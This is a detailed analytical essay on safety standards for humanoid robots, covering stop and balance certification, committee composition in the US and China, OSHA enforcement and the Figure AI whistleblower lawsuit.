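*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because existing standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. The four engineers work for Siemens, which sells safety controllers, and they used one to test how much conventional methods could do. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3-by-1.5-meter area with a light curtain across the open side. If a person broke the beams or pressed the stop button, the controller sent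 the robot a radio signal to stand still.

Everything up to the radio signal used components that suppliers can certify to the highest level, but the last step did not. The robot's ordinary onboard computer received the signal and sent a halt command to Unitree's own walking software. Ding and colleagues had no failure rate for that software and did not claim one. In a conventional Siemens installation, the last step is two contactors that cut the power. They make the old design certifiable, but a balancing robot has to do without them.

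They tentatively compare the robot's halt to a category 1 stop. But if the robot stays standing under power, its halt fits category 2 at least as well, and the existing emergency-stop standard doesn't allow category 2 stops. The new standard will have to settle this, if only by requiring the robot to sit or kneel before the power goes off.

### Three substitutes for cutting the power

A controlled halt or crouch is the most obvious substitute, but it doesn't work from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, ask from which positions it does. They fix a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground, and define for each state x of the robot

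V(x) is the probability that a stop beginning in x reaches that stance in time, without a fall or a forbidden collision.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some threshold α. To estimate V, Sun and colleagues took states from a real robot's logs, simulated a stop from each one, and recorded whether it succeeded. Most stops succeed and give little information, so their method concentrates on states near the boundary, where earlier estimates went wrong. They then trained a neural network on the results and ran it on a Unitree G1. The network warns when the robot is about to enter a state from which it couldn't stop safely, so the fallback can start before then.

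This gives the committee a usable definition of a safe stop. But the estimate holds only for one fallback controller and one known task, and comes from a learned model that itself needs checking. Ding and colleagues (three of whom also worked on the monitor) note that it produces a level of confidence, not a guarantee that anyone could certify.

The second substitute is distance. Engineers calculate it by multiplying a person's approach speed, usually 1.6 m/s for walking, by the time the machine needs to stop. If a humanoid takes two seconds to reach a stable stance, it has to begin when the person is still 3.2 meters away. If it might topple toward the person, engineers add its height, which brings the distance to about 4.8 meters for the average model. That is longer than the whole Siemens cell. A keep-out distance that large separates people from the robot much as a fence would. Wise pointed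 out that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while humanoids are meant to touch things.

The third is to limit force, as for cobots. This works for the arms but not for a fall. A 66 kg robot whose center of mass drops by 0.8 meters releases about 520 joules, over 300 times the energy calculated for a cobot hitting a person's chest at its limit. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but even part is enough to injure them. Crouching first helps here too. If the robot lowers its center of mass halfway before it loses power, the rest of the fall releases half the energy.

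A practical design would probably combine all three, with the robot slowing as people approach, crouching when they get close, and keeping its arms within the contact limits throughout.

### A goal without a test

According to Novanta, the working group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers. The case for this is strong. A two-legged robot might kneel, a four-legged one might lie down, and a wheeled one might put out a stand. If the standard required kneeling, it would rule out better solutions that nobody has thought of yet. Leaving the means open also gives some protection against capture, since a kneeling requirement could favor whichever company on the committee already had a robot that kneels well.

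The objection is that a goal without a test method is hard to fail. A hypothetical clause might read, "The robot shall reach a stable state after a stop command." One maker might test this ten times on a dry, level floor with the robot's hands empty, while another might test it on a ramp, mid-step, with the robot carrying a full tote. Both could claim to conform, and a court or customer would have no easy way to tell their claims apart.

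A committee can fix this without prescribing a design. It can specify the floor, the slope, the load, the walking speed and the moment in the step when the stop command comes, then set how many stops a laboratory must run and how many may end in a fall. Three hundred successful stops in a row, for example, would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in a hundred ends in a fall under those conditions. A robot could fail such a test, but passing it would still show far less reliability than factories expect from a safety function.

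### Three million hours

Factories express that reliability as a performance level, from a (lowest) to e, under ISO 13849-1. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the safety function fails dangerously in an hour of operation. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, requires a probability below one in a million.

One way to show such a rate is simply to run the robots and wait. Suppose the true rate is λ failures per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this chance has to be 5% or less, which means that λT must be at least ln 20, or very nearly 3. This is the rule of three: with no failures seen, the required time is

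T = 3 / λ.

For level d, that comes to 3 million hours, or 342 years for a single robot. Each robot in a fleet of 1,000 would need 3,000 hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | With 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 6 weeks |
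| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4 months |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3.4 years |

One dangerous failure during testing raises the requirement for level d to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. For example, a thousand robots in similar warehouses may never encounter a wet ramp, even if they would all slip on one.

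The stop function can be tested faster. If people trigger a stop about once in every 24 hours of operation, level d allows roughly one failure in 42,000 stops. Showing that takes 125,000 successful stops, and 1,000 robots could do 125 each in a few days. But this only works if the staged stops are like the real ones, and it doesn't cover the robot's ability to stay upright between stops. The robot needs that ability all the time, so it can only be tested over many hours of operation.

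Conventional safety parts avoid the problem because engineers can calculate their reliability. The detection and control stages in Siemens's reference installation have a combined rate of about 6 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers calculated this rate from the known working life of each part, the share of faults that the system detects by itself, and the use of two channels that rarely fail together, rather than running the parts for the 500 million hours it would take to show it directly. None of this applies to a learned balancing policy. It doesn't wear out like a switch, and if it responds wrongly to a situation, a second copy of the same model will make the same error.

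Committees also argue about the required level. In three meetings, the working group on ISO 10218 debated whether to require level d with an architecture called Category 3, in which no single fault disables the safety function. According to NSAI, the group accepted an Irish comment in January 2021 that kept this from becoming the only option. The Irish committee's chair at the time worked for the chip maker Analog Devices. The episode shows how much a small national committee can change with one well-prepared comment. It doesn't prove that anyone weakened the standard, since the alternative may well be just as safe.

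Software updates make testing by the hour even harder, because the hours count only for the version that ran. A fleet of 1,000 robots working day and night needs 125 days to reach 3 million hours. If the maker updates the balancing software every month, it would need about 4,200 robots to finish before the next update. A maker can reuse old evidence only by arguing that the update made nothing worse, which is hard to argue for a retrained model because training can alter behavior that nobody meant to change.

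### Keeping learned behavior out of the safety function

The same difficulty arose with cars before humanoids. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the functional safety standard for cars, pointed out that such standards expect engineers to specify fully what a component does and then verify it. A trained component learns from data that is necessarily incomplete, and its designers know that it will sometimes be wrong. The paper recommended setting separate requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify, and allowing machine learning only in individual components, not for a whole system end to end.

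Most engineers deal with this by keeping the learned part out of the safety function. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for cars, in which a complex AI component runs alongside a much simpler monitor that engineers can verify. If the monitor detects a failure, it uses another verified mechanism to move the car into a safe state. A researcher writing in Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* wants the same for robots, with zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical brake for when the AI fails.

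This should work for a humanoid's arms and its choice of tasks. A simple safety controller can cap the speed of a hand regardless of why the model is moving it. The legs are a problem because the robot can reach a safe state only if its balance software still works. If that software is a trained model, the safety function again includes a learned component.

A maker could avoid this by giving the robot a second, conventional balance controller that only stops the robot and makes it crouch. Engineers could specify this controller fully and leave it unchanged while they update everything else. It would still have to take over mid-step from a learned policy that may have just put the robot in an awkward position, a situation that Sun and colleagues try to predict.

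A separate ISO/IEC committee is working on the rules for AI in safety functions. It first produced a Technical Report, TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which describes risks and methods without setting requirements. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to DIN, the specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design or check safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, adds that it covers machine learning in detail. Comments on the draft of its third part, a collection of examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

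So the international rules are heading toward conditions for using learned components in safety functions, rather than a ban. TS 22440 will apply only together with an ordinary functional safety standard, so a robot committee still has to choose the level of reliability. The two committees can read each other's documents, and one of Exponent's engineers in the humanoid group has said he brings in knowledge from the AI committee.

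The published scope of ISO 25785-1 mentions neither learned components nor a performance level, and the committee draft is not public. When the enquiry draft appears, the most important question will be whether the safety function includes the robot's balance. If it does, and the standard requires performance level d, makers with learned balance controllers will have great trouble showing that they comply. If balance is left out, a humanoid could have a certified stop button, light curtain and radio link and still fall on someone nearby.

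## Robot standards in the United States

The United States votes on the balancing-robot standard through a trade association, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), which runs the group that decides the American position at ISO. A3 also develops the national standard for industrial robots and promotes the industry that has to follow it. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no rule specific to robots, so A3's standard often serves as evidence of what a careful employer should have done.

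### One association, three roles

The national standard for industrial robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organizations to develop American standards and approves the results. A3 (2025) published the first two parts in September 2025, adopting the two parts of ISO 10218. By ANSI's count, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Van der Hoeven (2025) reported in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that Canada's standards association was preparing to publish the same material.

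A3 contributed to the ISO text that it adopted. Its subcommittee on robot safety followed the ISO working group closely and gave it "personnel and substantive input", according to A3's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025). This exchange goes back decades. The Robotic Industries Association (RIA), which is now part of A3, had sent a delegation to all 25 meetings of the ISO group by the time it published *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised*. That paper explained that ISO had used the 1999 American edition to update its own 1992 standard, and that the United States would adopt the result. Americans who wanted to change a clause therefore needed to do so during the drafting at ISO rather than in 2025.

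Part 3 is an American text that covers the duties of companies that use robots. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reported that A3 wrote it with American and Canadian experts because ISO standards don't set requirements for users. Users previously had only a technical report, RIA (2019), which used "shall" and "should" to show how important a point was without making it a requirement. The change matters for enforcement because OSHA regulates employers, including factories that use robots, while Parts 1 and 2 are mainly for the companies that build and install the robots.

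A3's second role is to run the US delegation. For each ISO committee, a technical advisory group decides the American position, and an administrator accredited by ANSI organizes the group. Carole Franklin, A3's director of standards development for robotics, and employees of two humanoid makers jointly lead the delegation on balancing robots. Franklin's *From The Desk of Our Safety Director* lists the business of two advisory group meetings in May 2016: choosing delegates for a working group in Gothenburg and agreeing on the comments they would bring.

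The third role is advocacy. A3 calls itself "the leading global advocate for the benefits of automating" and says it has more than 1,400 member organizations, including manufacturers, suppliers, robot users and universities. In March 2025 it took robot makers to Capitol Hill to ask Congress for a national robotics strategy. It also earns money from safety training and conferences, and from sales of the standard, which starts at $655.

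None of this proves that lobbying has weakened a clause. A3 has the same commercial reason as the robot makers to want a respected standard, and its president, Jeff Burnstein, called publishing this one "perhaps the most important thing A3 can do". But A3 would find it awkward to publish a requirement that kept some of its largest members' products off the market.

Trade associations often do this work in the United States. ANSI has also accredited MHI, which represents the material handling industry and bases its procedures on ANSI's (MHI 2022). ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists INCITS, a committee that belongs to the technology industry's trade association, as administrator for information technology, which includes the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The government could run these groups itself, but it would have to pay for them and find the engineers.

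According to Franklin's page, the drafting committees are in principle open to "anyone with a direct and material interest", which would include a warehouse worker. A voting member who represents a company needs the employer's backing, to ensure that the member can travel to meetings. In 2014, ISHN's *Robot safety standards move forward* reported that the American subcommittee met three or four times a year around the country, and the ISO group met three times a year in North America, Europe and Asia. Anyone who wanted to follow both had to make six or seven trips a year.

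### The one-third rule

Under ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, the rules for developing any American National Standard, no single interest category should dominate the body that votes, a safeguard that ISO's working groups lack. For safety standards, this usually means that no category holds more than a third of the seats. For other standards, no category may have a majority. The basic categories are producers, users and general interest, and a standards developer can add others that suit its subject, such as labor, insurers or regulators.

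The balance rule applies to the people who vote on the standard, who may not be the people who write it. RIA's 2019 report mentions a drafting subcommittee for R15.06 and a separate approval committee, and the rule is meant for the approval committee. It doesn't apply to the ISO working group, which wrote most of the text. For Parts 1 and 2, the balanced American committee therefore came in at the end, when its main choice was whether to accept a document that other countries had already agreed on.

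Outsiders can't easily check the balance. A3's announcement of the new edition doesn't list the voters or their categories. PLC Masters' *ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025*, a vendor's blog post, names Todd Dickey, a safety consultant at Honda, as chair of the drafting subcommittee and Bill Edwards, of the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, as vice-chair. It describes the members as integrators, suppliers, researchers, users and A3 staff. This one-line summary doesn't mention unions or regulators, but it may be incomplete.

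Standards developers can be more open than A3. APA, a trade association for engineered wood, published a 2017 ballot that gives every member's name, category and vote on each item. Anyone can use it to count the seats in each category and see whether manufacturers voted together. ANSI audits the developers it accredits, so there is some check on A3's balance, but the public can't verify the result.

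Even a complete roster would only partly show whether a committee is balanced, because the answer depends on how the developer defines the categories. APA's ballot has four: manufacturer, supplier, user and general interest. Manufacturers and their suppliers could each hold a third of the seats on such a committee, for a combined two-thirds. The table shows the same problem for a hypothetical robot committee with 30 seats.

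| Members | Seats | With three categories | With five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot makers | 8 | Producer | Robot maker |
| Component suppliers | 6 | Producer | Supplier |
| Integrators | 6 | Producer | Integrator |
| Employers that use robots | 6 | User | User |
| Two consultants, a regulator and a union | 4 | General interest | General interest |
| **Largest category** | | **20 of 30** | **8 of 30** |

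If the committee's members are sorted into three categories, producers hold two-thirds of the seats and the committee badly fails the test, but the same members pass comfortably if sorted into five. ANSI cites approval by two-thirds of those voting as an example of consensus, and the 20 members who sell or install robots could reach that threshold without any other votes.

Separate categories can still be justified. A company that sells light curtains gains from a clause requiring them, while the robot maker and the integrator may have to pay for them. Grouping all three together would hide that disagreement. But they share an interest in keeping down the total cost of an installation and in limiting what a supplier owes an injured worker. Whether they count as one interest or three depends on the clause, yet the categories stay the same for every clause.

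The user category has a different problem, which is that the "user" of an industrial robot is the employer, not the person standing next to it. Employers pay for injuries through insurance premiums and lost production, so they have some reason to want strict rules for makers, but they also pay for fences, training and slower robots. Some employers also own robot makers. Hyundai, for example, runs car plants and controls Boston Dynamics, and one of its plant managers could reasonably sit on the committee as a user.

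General interest is the hardest category to interpret because its members' income may come from any of the other categories. The consultancy Exponent, whose two engineers joined the delegation through A3, doesn't make robots and would probably fall here. A university laboratory funded by a robot maker might too. Neither necessarily favors the industry, and consultants often know more about accidents than anyone else on the committee. Still, listing each voter's employer and main sources of income alongside the category would let readers judge the committee without relying on the labels.

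### How OSHA uses a voluntary standard

American inspectors can't fine a company just for violating R15.06. According to RIA's 2019 report, the standards are voluntary, and RIA doesn't determine whether any robot, manufacturer or user complies. Any force the standard has in a factory comes mostly from OSHA.

OSHA begins with existing rules that are decades old but apply to robots. One requires employers to guard machines so that people stay clear of dangerous moving parts. Another, the lockout rule, requires them to cut off and secure a machine's energy before anyone services it. In 2016 a robot at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama, crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker who had entered its cell to clear a fault. OSHA proposed fines of about $2.5 million against the plant and two staffing agencies, and Ajin later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge involving the lockout rule.

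Where no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the 1970 workplace safety statute. It requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To make a citation hold up, OSHA has to prove four things:

1. The employer failed to remove a hazard to which its employees were exposed.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
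3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

A consensus standard helps most with the second and fourth. Suppose a warehouse lets people work beside a robot arm that can pin them against a rack, and nobody has measured how hard it presses. An inspector could cite R15.06 as evidence that the industry knows about trapping. The inspector could also use its contact limits and test methods to show that a remedy exists and that other companies use it. The citation would allege a violation of the general duty clause, with the standard as supporting evidence. The warehouse could reply that it had protected people in some other way. It could also argue that the contact limits aren't requirements because they are in an informative annex. That matters less here than in a dispute over conformity, since even informative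 text can show what an industry knows.

According to Franklin's page, OSHA relies on standards such as R15.06 when deciding whether employers comply with its regulations. In 2017 RIA formed an alliance with OSHA and NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety, to spread information about working beside robots and to identify gaps in research. The alliance was useful publicity for safety and for R15.06, which RIA sells. Franklin told Robotics & Automation News (2017) that the association wanted every integrator and user in the country to know the practices in "our R15.06 standard", and that the partnership would help.

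This arrangement is weak for new machines. OSHA's case is strongest where the industry has already written down both the hazard and the remedy, so inspectors have less to cite if the industry is slow to write a standard, even though a new machine may be more dangerous than the old ones. Humanoids are in this position until the ISO standard for balancing robots is finished and A3 adopts it. The older rules also fit them poorly. A guard keeps people away from a machine that stays in one place, but humanoids move around. The lockout rule covers servicing rather than ordinary work, and a humanoid can fall when its power is cut unless someone has first laid it down or hung it from a frame.

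Where no standard exists, OSHA can still cite an employer by showing that the particular employer knew of the danger, for example from accident reports or its own engineers' warnings. But inspectors usually arrive after somebody has been hurt, and the fines are modest for a large company. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and ten times that for a willful one. States may run their own programs instead, as California does, if those programs are at least as effective as OSHA's.

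In July 2025, OSHA proposed to stop applying the general duty clause to risks, such as a stunt performer's fall, that are inseparable from certain professional activities, mainly in sport and entertainment. The clause would still cover a robot's fall in a factory. The larger change for robots in 2025 was the new edition of R15.06, which gave inspectors a more detailed account of known hazards without any action by Congress or OSHA.

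### What the IEEE study group recommended

An IEEE study group, working outside A3, made the most systematic American attempt to list the standards missing for humanoids. The group had more than 60 members, worked for over a year and published its final report in September 2025, according to Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*. Its leader, Aaron Prather, runs the robotics program at the standards body ASTM. He said the members ranged from industry leaders to academic researchers and regulators, and that reconciling their priorities was the hardest part. The group also interviewed robot vendors and the companies that use their products.

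The group's job was to find the gaps and suggest who should fill them. It was not a standards committee, so no balance rule applied and its members had no standard to approve. It recommended that standards bodies coordinate their work in three areas.

- **Classification.** Standards bodies need a shared way to describe humanoids by their physical abilities, the complexity of their behavior and the places where they work. The members argued about this more than about most of the report.
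- **Stability.** The group wanted measurable criteria for balance, test methods, and safety standards that cover how a robot falls as well as how it stays up.
- **Interaction with people.** This covers safety in shared tasks, behavior that bystanders can interpret, and training for users.

Classification may determine how strictly the others apply. If a robot in a closed warehouse and one in a hospital corridor fall into different classes with different tests, a maker may lobby for a definition that puts its product in the easier class. The members may have argued heatedly over categories for this reason, or simply because they found humanoids hard to define.

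Prather expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies would not be able to deploy humanoids in volume until 2027 at the earliest, and not safely alongside people until the standards were ratified. It is plausible that cautious customers will wait that long, but no American rule makes a company wait for a humanoid standard before putting robots to work.

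The published report, written partly by industry, treats falls and loss of balance as hazards. Even before any standard exists, an OSHA lawyer could use it to show that the industry recognized those hazards, much as the lawyer would use a finished standard. It would be less help in proving that a feasible remedy existed.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI gives some idea of what a safety engineer can do while no binding standard exists. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls the allegations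 "falsehoods" that it will discredit in court.

Gruendel's account remains unproven. He joined in October 2024 and, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, says he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risk. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* adds that Gruendel's weekly safety meetings with Adcock allegedly became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly.

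Gruendel says a detailed safety plan shown to prospective investors in 2025 contributed to their decision to invest. Edelberg then allegedly cut the plan back, and Gruendel warned that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". If that is what happened, it shows the limits of relying on investors in place of a regulator, because they can insist on a safety plan before they invest but have much less leverage afterwards.

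The best-known allegation concerns impact tests on the Figure 02 robot in July 2025. Gruendel says that it moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The press accounts don't specify which part of the body the pain threshold was for or how large the contact area was, and both matter a great deal. Twenty times the ISO/TS 15066 limits for sustained contact would be 1,300 N at the face and 2,800 N at the chest. An independent laboratory could settle much of this by repeating the test with a force sensor. The result would show how hard the robot can hit, but not how often it might hit someone that hard, which depends on its software and on how close people stand.

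The complaint also describes near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. In another, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025), a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel says Figure dropped its plan to certify an emergency stop, and that it removed a safety feature because Edelberg disliked how it looked. The company dismissed him on 2 September, about five weeks after a favorable review and a $10,000 raise. He says it cited a change of business direction at the time.

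That sequence is awkward for Figure, which now has to explain why it dismissed someone for poor performance so soon after praising him. In Figure's favor, Kalil found that Gruendel had written on LinkedIn in June 2025 that the company's approach to development "consistently prioritizes the highest risks". The post was mainly about the robot's battery, which he credited partly to "rigorous adherence to relevant consensus standards". He had no such standards to appeal to for a walking robot, so he had to persuade his own managers. Figure had also shown some public interest in the problem. The heise online article *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reported that the company was setting up a center for humanoid safety.

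The legal claims rest on employment law. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists two sections of California's Labor Code and a claim of wrongful termination in violation of public policy. One section protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Under the other, a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding whether the robot was unsafe. Figure could also win even if the robot was dangerous, by showing that it had other reasons to dismiss him.

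If there had been a binding humanoid standard, Gruendel could have told his managers that dropping the emergency stop broke a particular clause, and a court could have compared his warning with the text. Without one, he has to rely on an employer's general duties. It is less clear that a standard would have protected Figure's employees. Product standards usually apply when a maker sells a machine, and most of the alleged dangers involved robots that Figure was still developing on its own premises. California's workplace rules already covered those employees. If the complaint is accurate, Gruendel's written warnings would have given an inspector unusually good evidence that Figure recognized the hazard. But employers generally have to report only serious injuries and deaths, so inspectors may never have heard about the punched refrigerator.

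This also discourages companies from recording near misses and writing down their safety requirements, because those records can later be used as evidence against them. Mandatory near-miss reporting would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, and it would give the people drafting humanoid standards data that they now have to get from the makers.

By early December 2026 no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). By then Figure had moved on to a newer model, Figure 03. Adcock said in November that the company had well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. In September it reported testing its robots in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay, where they completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56%. Adcock hopes to have a robot that can do several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, but says Figure will not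 sell it to consumers until the company has proved it safe and reliable. Under current American law, Figure will largely decide for itself what counts as proof, subject to general consumer product law and the risk of being sued.

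## The 76 members of China's humanoid robot committee

In China, anyone can look up who sits on the humanoid standards committee and whom they work for, which isn't possible for the ISO working group or for A3's voters. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up the committee, called MIIT/TC08, on 26 December 2025 with 76 members. An English version of the roster is SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots*. (SESEC is a European project that follows standardization in China.)

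The committee writes sector standards, meaning standards for a single industry. Under the *行业标准管理办法* (2023), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), these are recommended unless a law or the cabinet makes an exception, and they may not contain licensing or approval requirements. The committee therefore can't normally use them to force a robot maker to do anything. But Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in its secretariat, told Yang (2026) that work had begun on several mandatory national standards and that the committee wanted to build a database of accidents.

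### Counting the seats

The count below groups members by the employer listed on the roster. State-owned companies count as companies. Companies hold 40 of the 76 seats (53%), universities hold 14, and the ministry, research institutes and learned societies hold the other 22.

| Group | Seats | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and component makers | 24 | 32% | Unitree, AgiBot, XPeng |
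| Software and network companies | 5 | 7% | Baidu, Huawei |
| Innovation centers set up as companies | 5 | 7% | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Companies more likely to use robots | 6 | 8% | China Southern Power Grid, Chery, JD.com |
| Universities | 14 | 18% | Tsinghua, Peking |
| The ministry and bodies attached to it | 12 | 16% | China Electronics Standardization Institute |
| Other institutes | 10 | 13% | Three from the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

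Companies have a majority only if the innovation centers, which develop shared robot technology with state backing, count as companies. If the centers count as part of the state, the companies' share falls to 46%. Three other members are hard to classify: an artificial intelligence institute in Shanghai, a defense electronics institute and a regional technology center. Counting these three and the innovation centers as companies would raise the share to 57%.

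Sorting members by employer also hides their ties to other organizations. Xiong Youjun represents the Beijing innovation center on the committee, but *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) also links him to the robot maker UBTech, which has its own seat.

Only six companies look more like buyers of robots than sellers. Even that count may be too high, because Chery, one of the six, may belong with the sellers. According to *Embodied AI*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, many Chinese electric car makers have added robots to their business. China Southern Power Grid is the clearest user. Its staff would work near the robots, and a humanoid that fell over in a substation could do expensive damage.

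Users may already have some influence on the agenda. Tang (2026) reported in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* that the ministry was considering standards for humanoids in home-appliance factories and in substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points. The appliance makers Haier and Hisense both have seats on the committee.

ANSI's one-third limit on any single interest doesn't apply in China. The 24 robot and component makers make up 32% of the committee, just under that limit. Counting the five software and network companies in the same category would raise the share to 38%, above the limit.

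### Who runs it

Xie Shaofeng, the ministry's chief engineer, chairs the committee. Four of the five deputy chairs come from companies: Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree; Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot; and the heads of the Shanghai and Beijing innovation centers, Jiang Lei and Xiong. The fifth is Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, who is also secretary-general. (The English roster gives the name as Liang Jing.)

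The secretary-general is responsible for daily operations, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Liang's three deputies all come from institutes attached to the ministry, and Liang's employer is directly under the ministry, as Cheung notes. That employer hosts the secretariat and, under MIIT's founding plan for the committee (*工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*), helps fund it. Companies hold most of the deputy chairs, but people from the ministry's own organizations run the secretariat. Zhitongcaijing (2025) reported that members approved the charter, the secretariat's working rules and the drafting procedure at their first meeting. The secretariat had presumably written these beforehand.

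The committee began with six working groups, including one for safety, WG6. In July 2026 it added a seventh, for data, according to Ma (2026), in *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*. It isn't publicly clear who leads WG6. The roster doesn't assign members to groups, and SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* identifies co-chairs, including experts from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, only for the group on robot brains and computing. This gap is serious because drafters have an advantage, and someone from Unitree and someone from a state testing laboratory would probably disagree about how many times a robot may fall before it fails a test.

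### From 65 names to 76

The ministry published a first list in November 2025, with 65 names and the same chair and deputy chairs. At that point the committee was to cover only humanoid robots. By December its title also included "embodied intelligence", and it had 11 more members.

The ministry seems to have added people without replacing many. TechNode, KrASIA's *China forms humanoid robot committee* and Cheung together identify 25 members or employers from the first list, and all 25 are on the final roster. If nobody left, companies had between 45% and 62% of the original 65 seats, depending on how many newcomers work for companies. The expansion could therefore have given companies their majority or reduced it.

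### Who is missing

The committee has no members from trade unions, consumer groups or insurers. German accident insurers paid for much of the evidence behind the cobot limits, and nobody on the Chinese committee has the same financial reason to prevent injuries. SAMR, which regulates product quality, has no seat either. One member comes from an institute under the Ministry of Emergency Management. The ministry is also responsible for workplace safety, but the institute deals with natural disasters, and its member is probably there because robots may one day search collapsed buildings. SESEC reports that every company on the committee is Chinese-owned.

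The founding plan made this outcome likely. It called for industrial and technical experts from companies, research institutes and universities, and didn't mention consumers or workers, although it covered robots for home care and entertainment.

National committees in China are supposed to have a broader membership, drawn from producers, operators, users, consumers and the public interest, according to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for applicants, *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*. But the humanoid committee belongs to a ministry, and the draft membership rules described in ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016) applied only to committees under the national standards administration.

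The humanoid committee could have had a different mix of members. A SAMR official chairs the national committee for consumer product safety, and its vice chairs include officials responsible for customs inspection and elderly care, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC508 Committee Re-election and Composition Plan* (2026). An official responsible for elderly care on the humanoid committee could have asked whether a robot that is safe beside a factory worker is also safe beside an 85-year-old. A union seat might have added less, because China's official union federation answers to the Communist Party.

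For now, the public contributes to the standards mostly after the robots go on sale. In China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), Liang and Jiang advise people to start using humanoids gradually and form good habits, and promise that the committee will consider user feedback when it writes standards for particular settings. Such feedback helps find faults, but some faults will injure people before they are reported.

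### Defense links and a rival committee

Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, sees the committee mainly as a military project. One member works for an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, which supplies the armed forces. Others come from universities with close ties to defense research, including some of the "Seven Sons of National Defense". Huawei, ZTE, SenseTime and China Mobile are all subject to US restrictions or designations. Cheung concludes that the committee will probably produce standards for robots that are "dual-use by design", with features such as secure communications and resistance to electronic interference.

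The affiliations are real, but they don't fully support Cheung's conclusion. Cheung wrote in December 2025, before the committee had issued anything, and inferred the content of the standards from where the members work. The same universities are among China's best in engineering, so a purely civilian committee would probably want them too. Cheung also presents the disaster institute as part of the paramilitary police, although it belongs to a civilian ministry.

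The humanoid committee's roster lists nobody from the Central Military Commission or the defense industry agency. By contrast, the national committee on information technology has a vice chair from each, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026).

That information technology committee's subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC42, is a rival to the humanoid committee and began working on standards for embodied AI first. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs SC42's secretariat, and by early 2026 it had led 12 projects in the field and released its own benchmark. SESEC speculates that the new committee will complicate a competition that began in 2024, when the ministry created its own AI committee.

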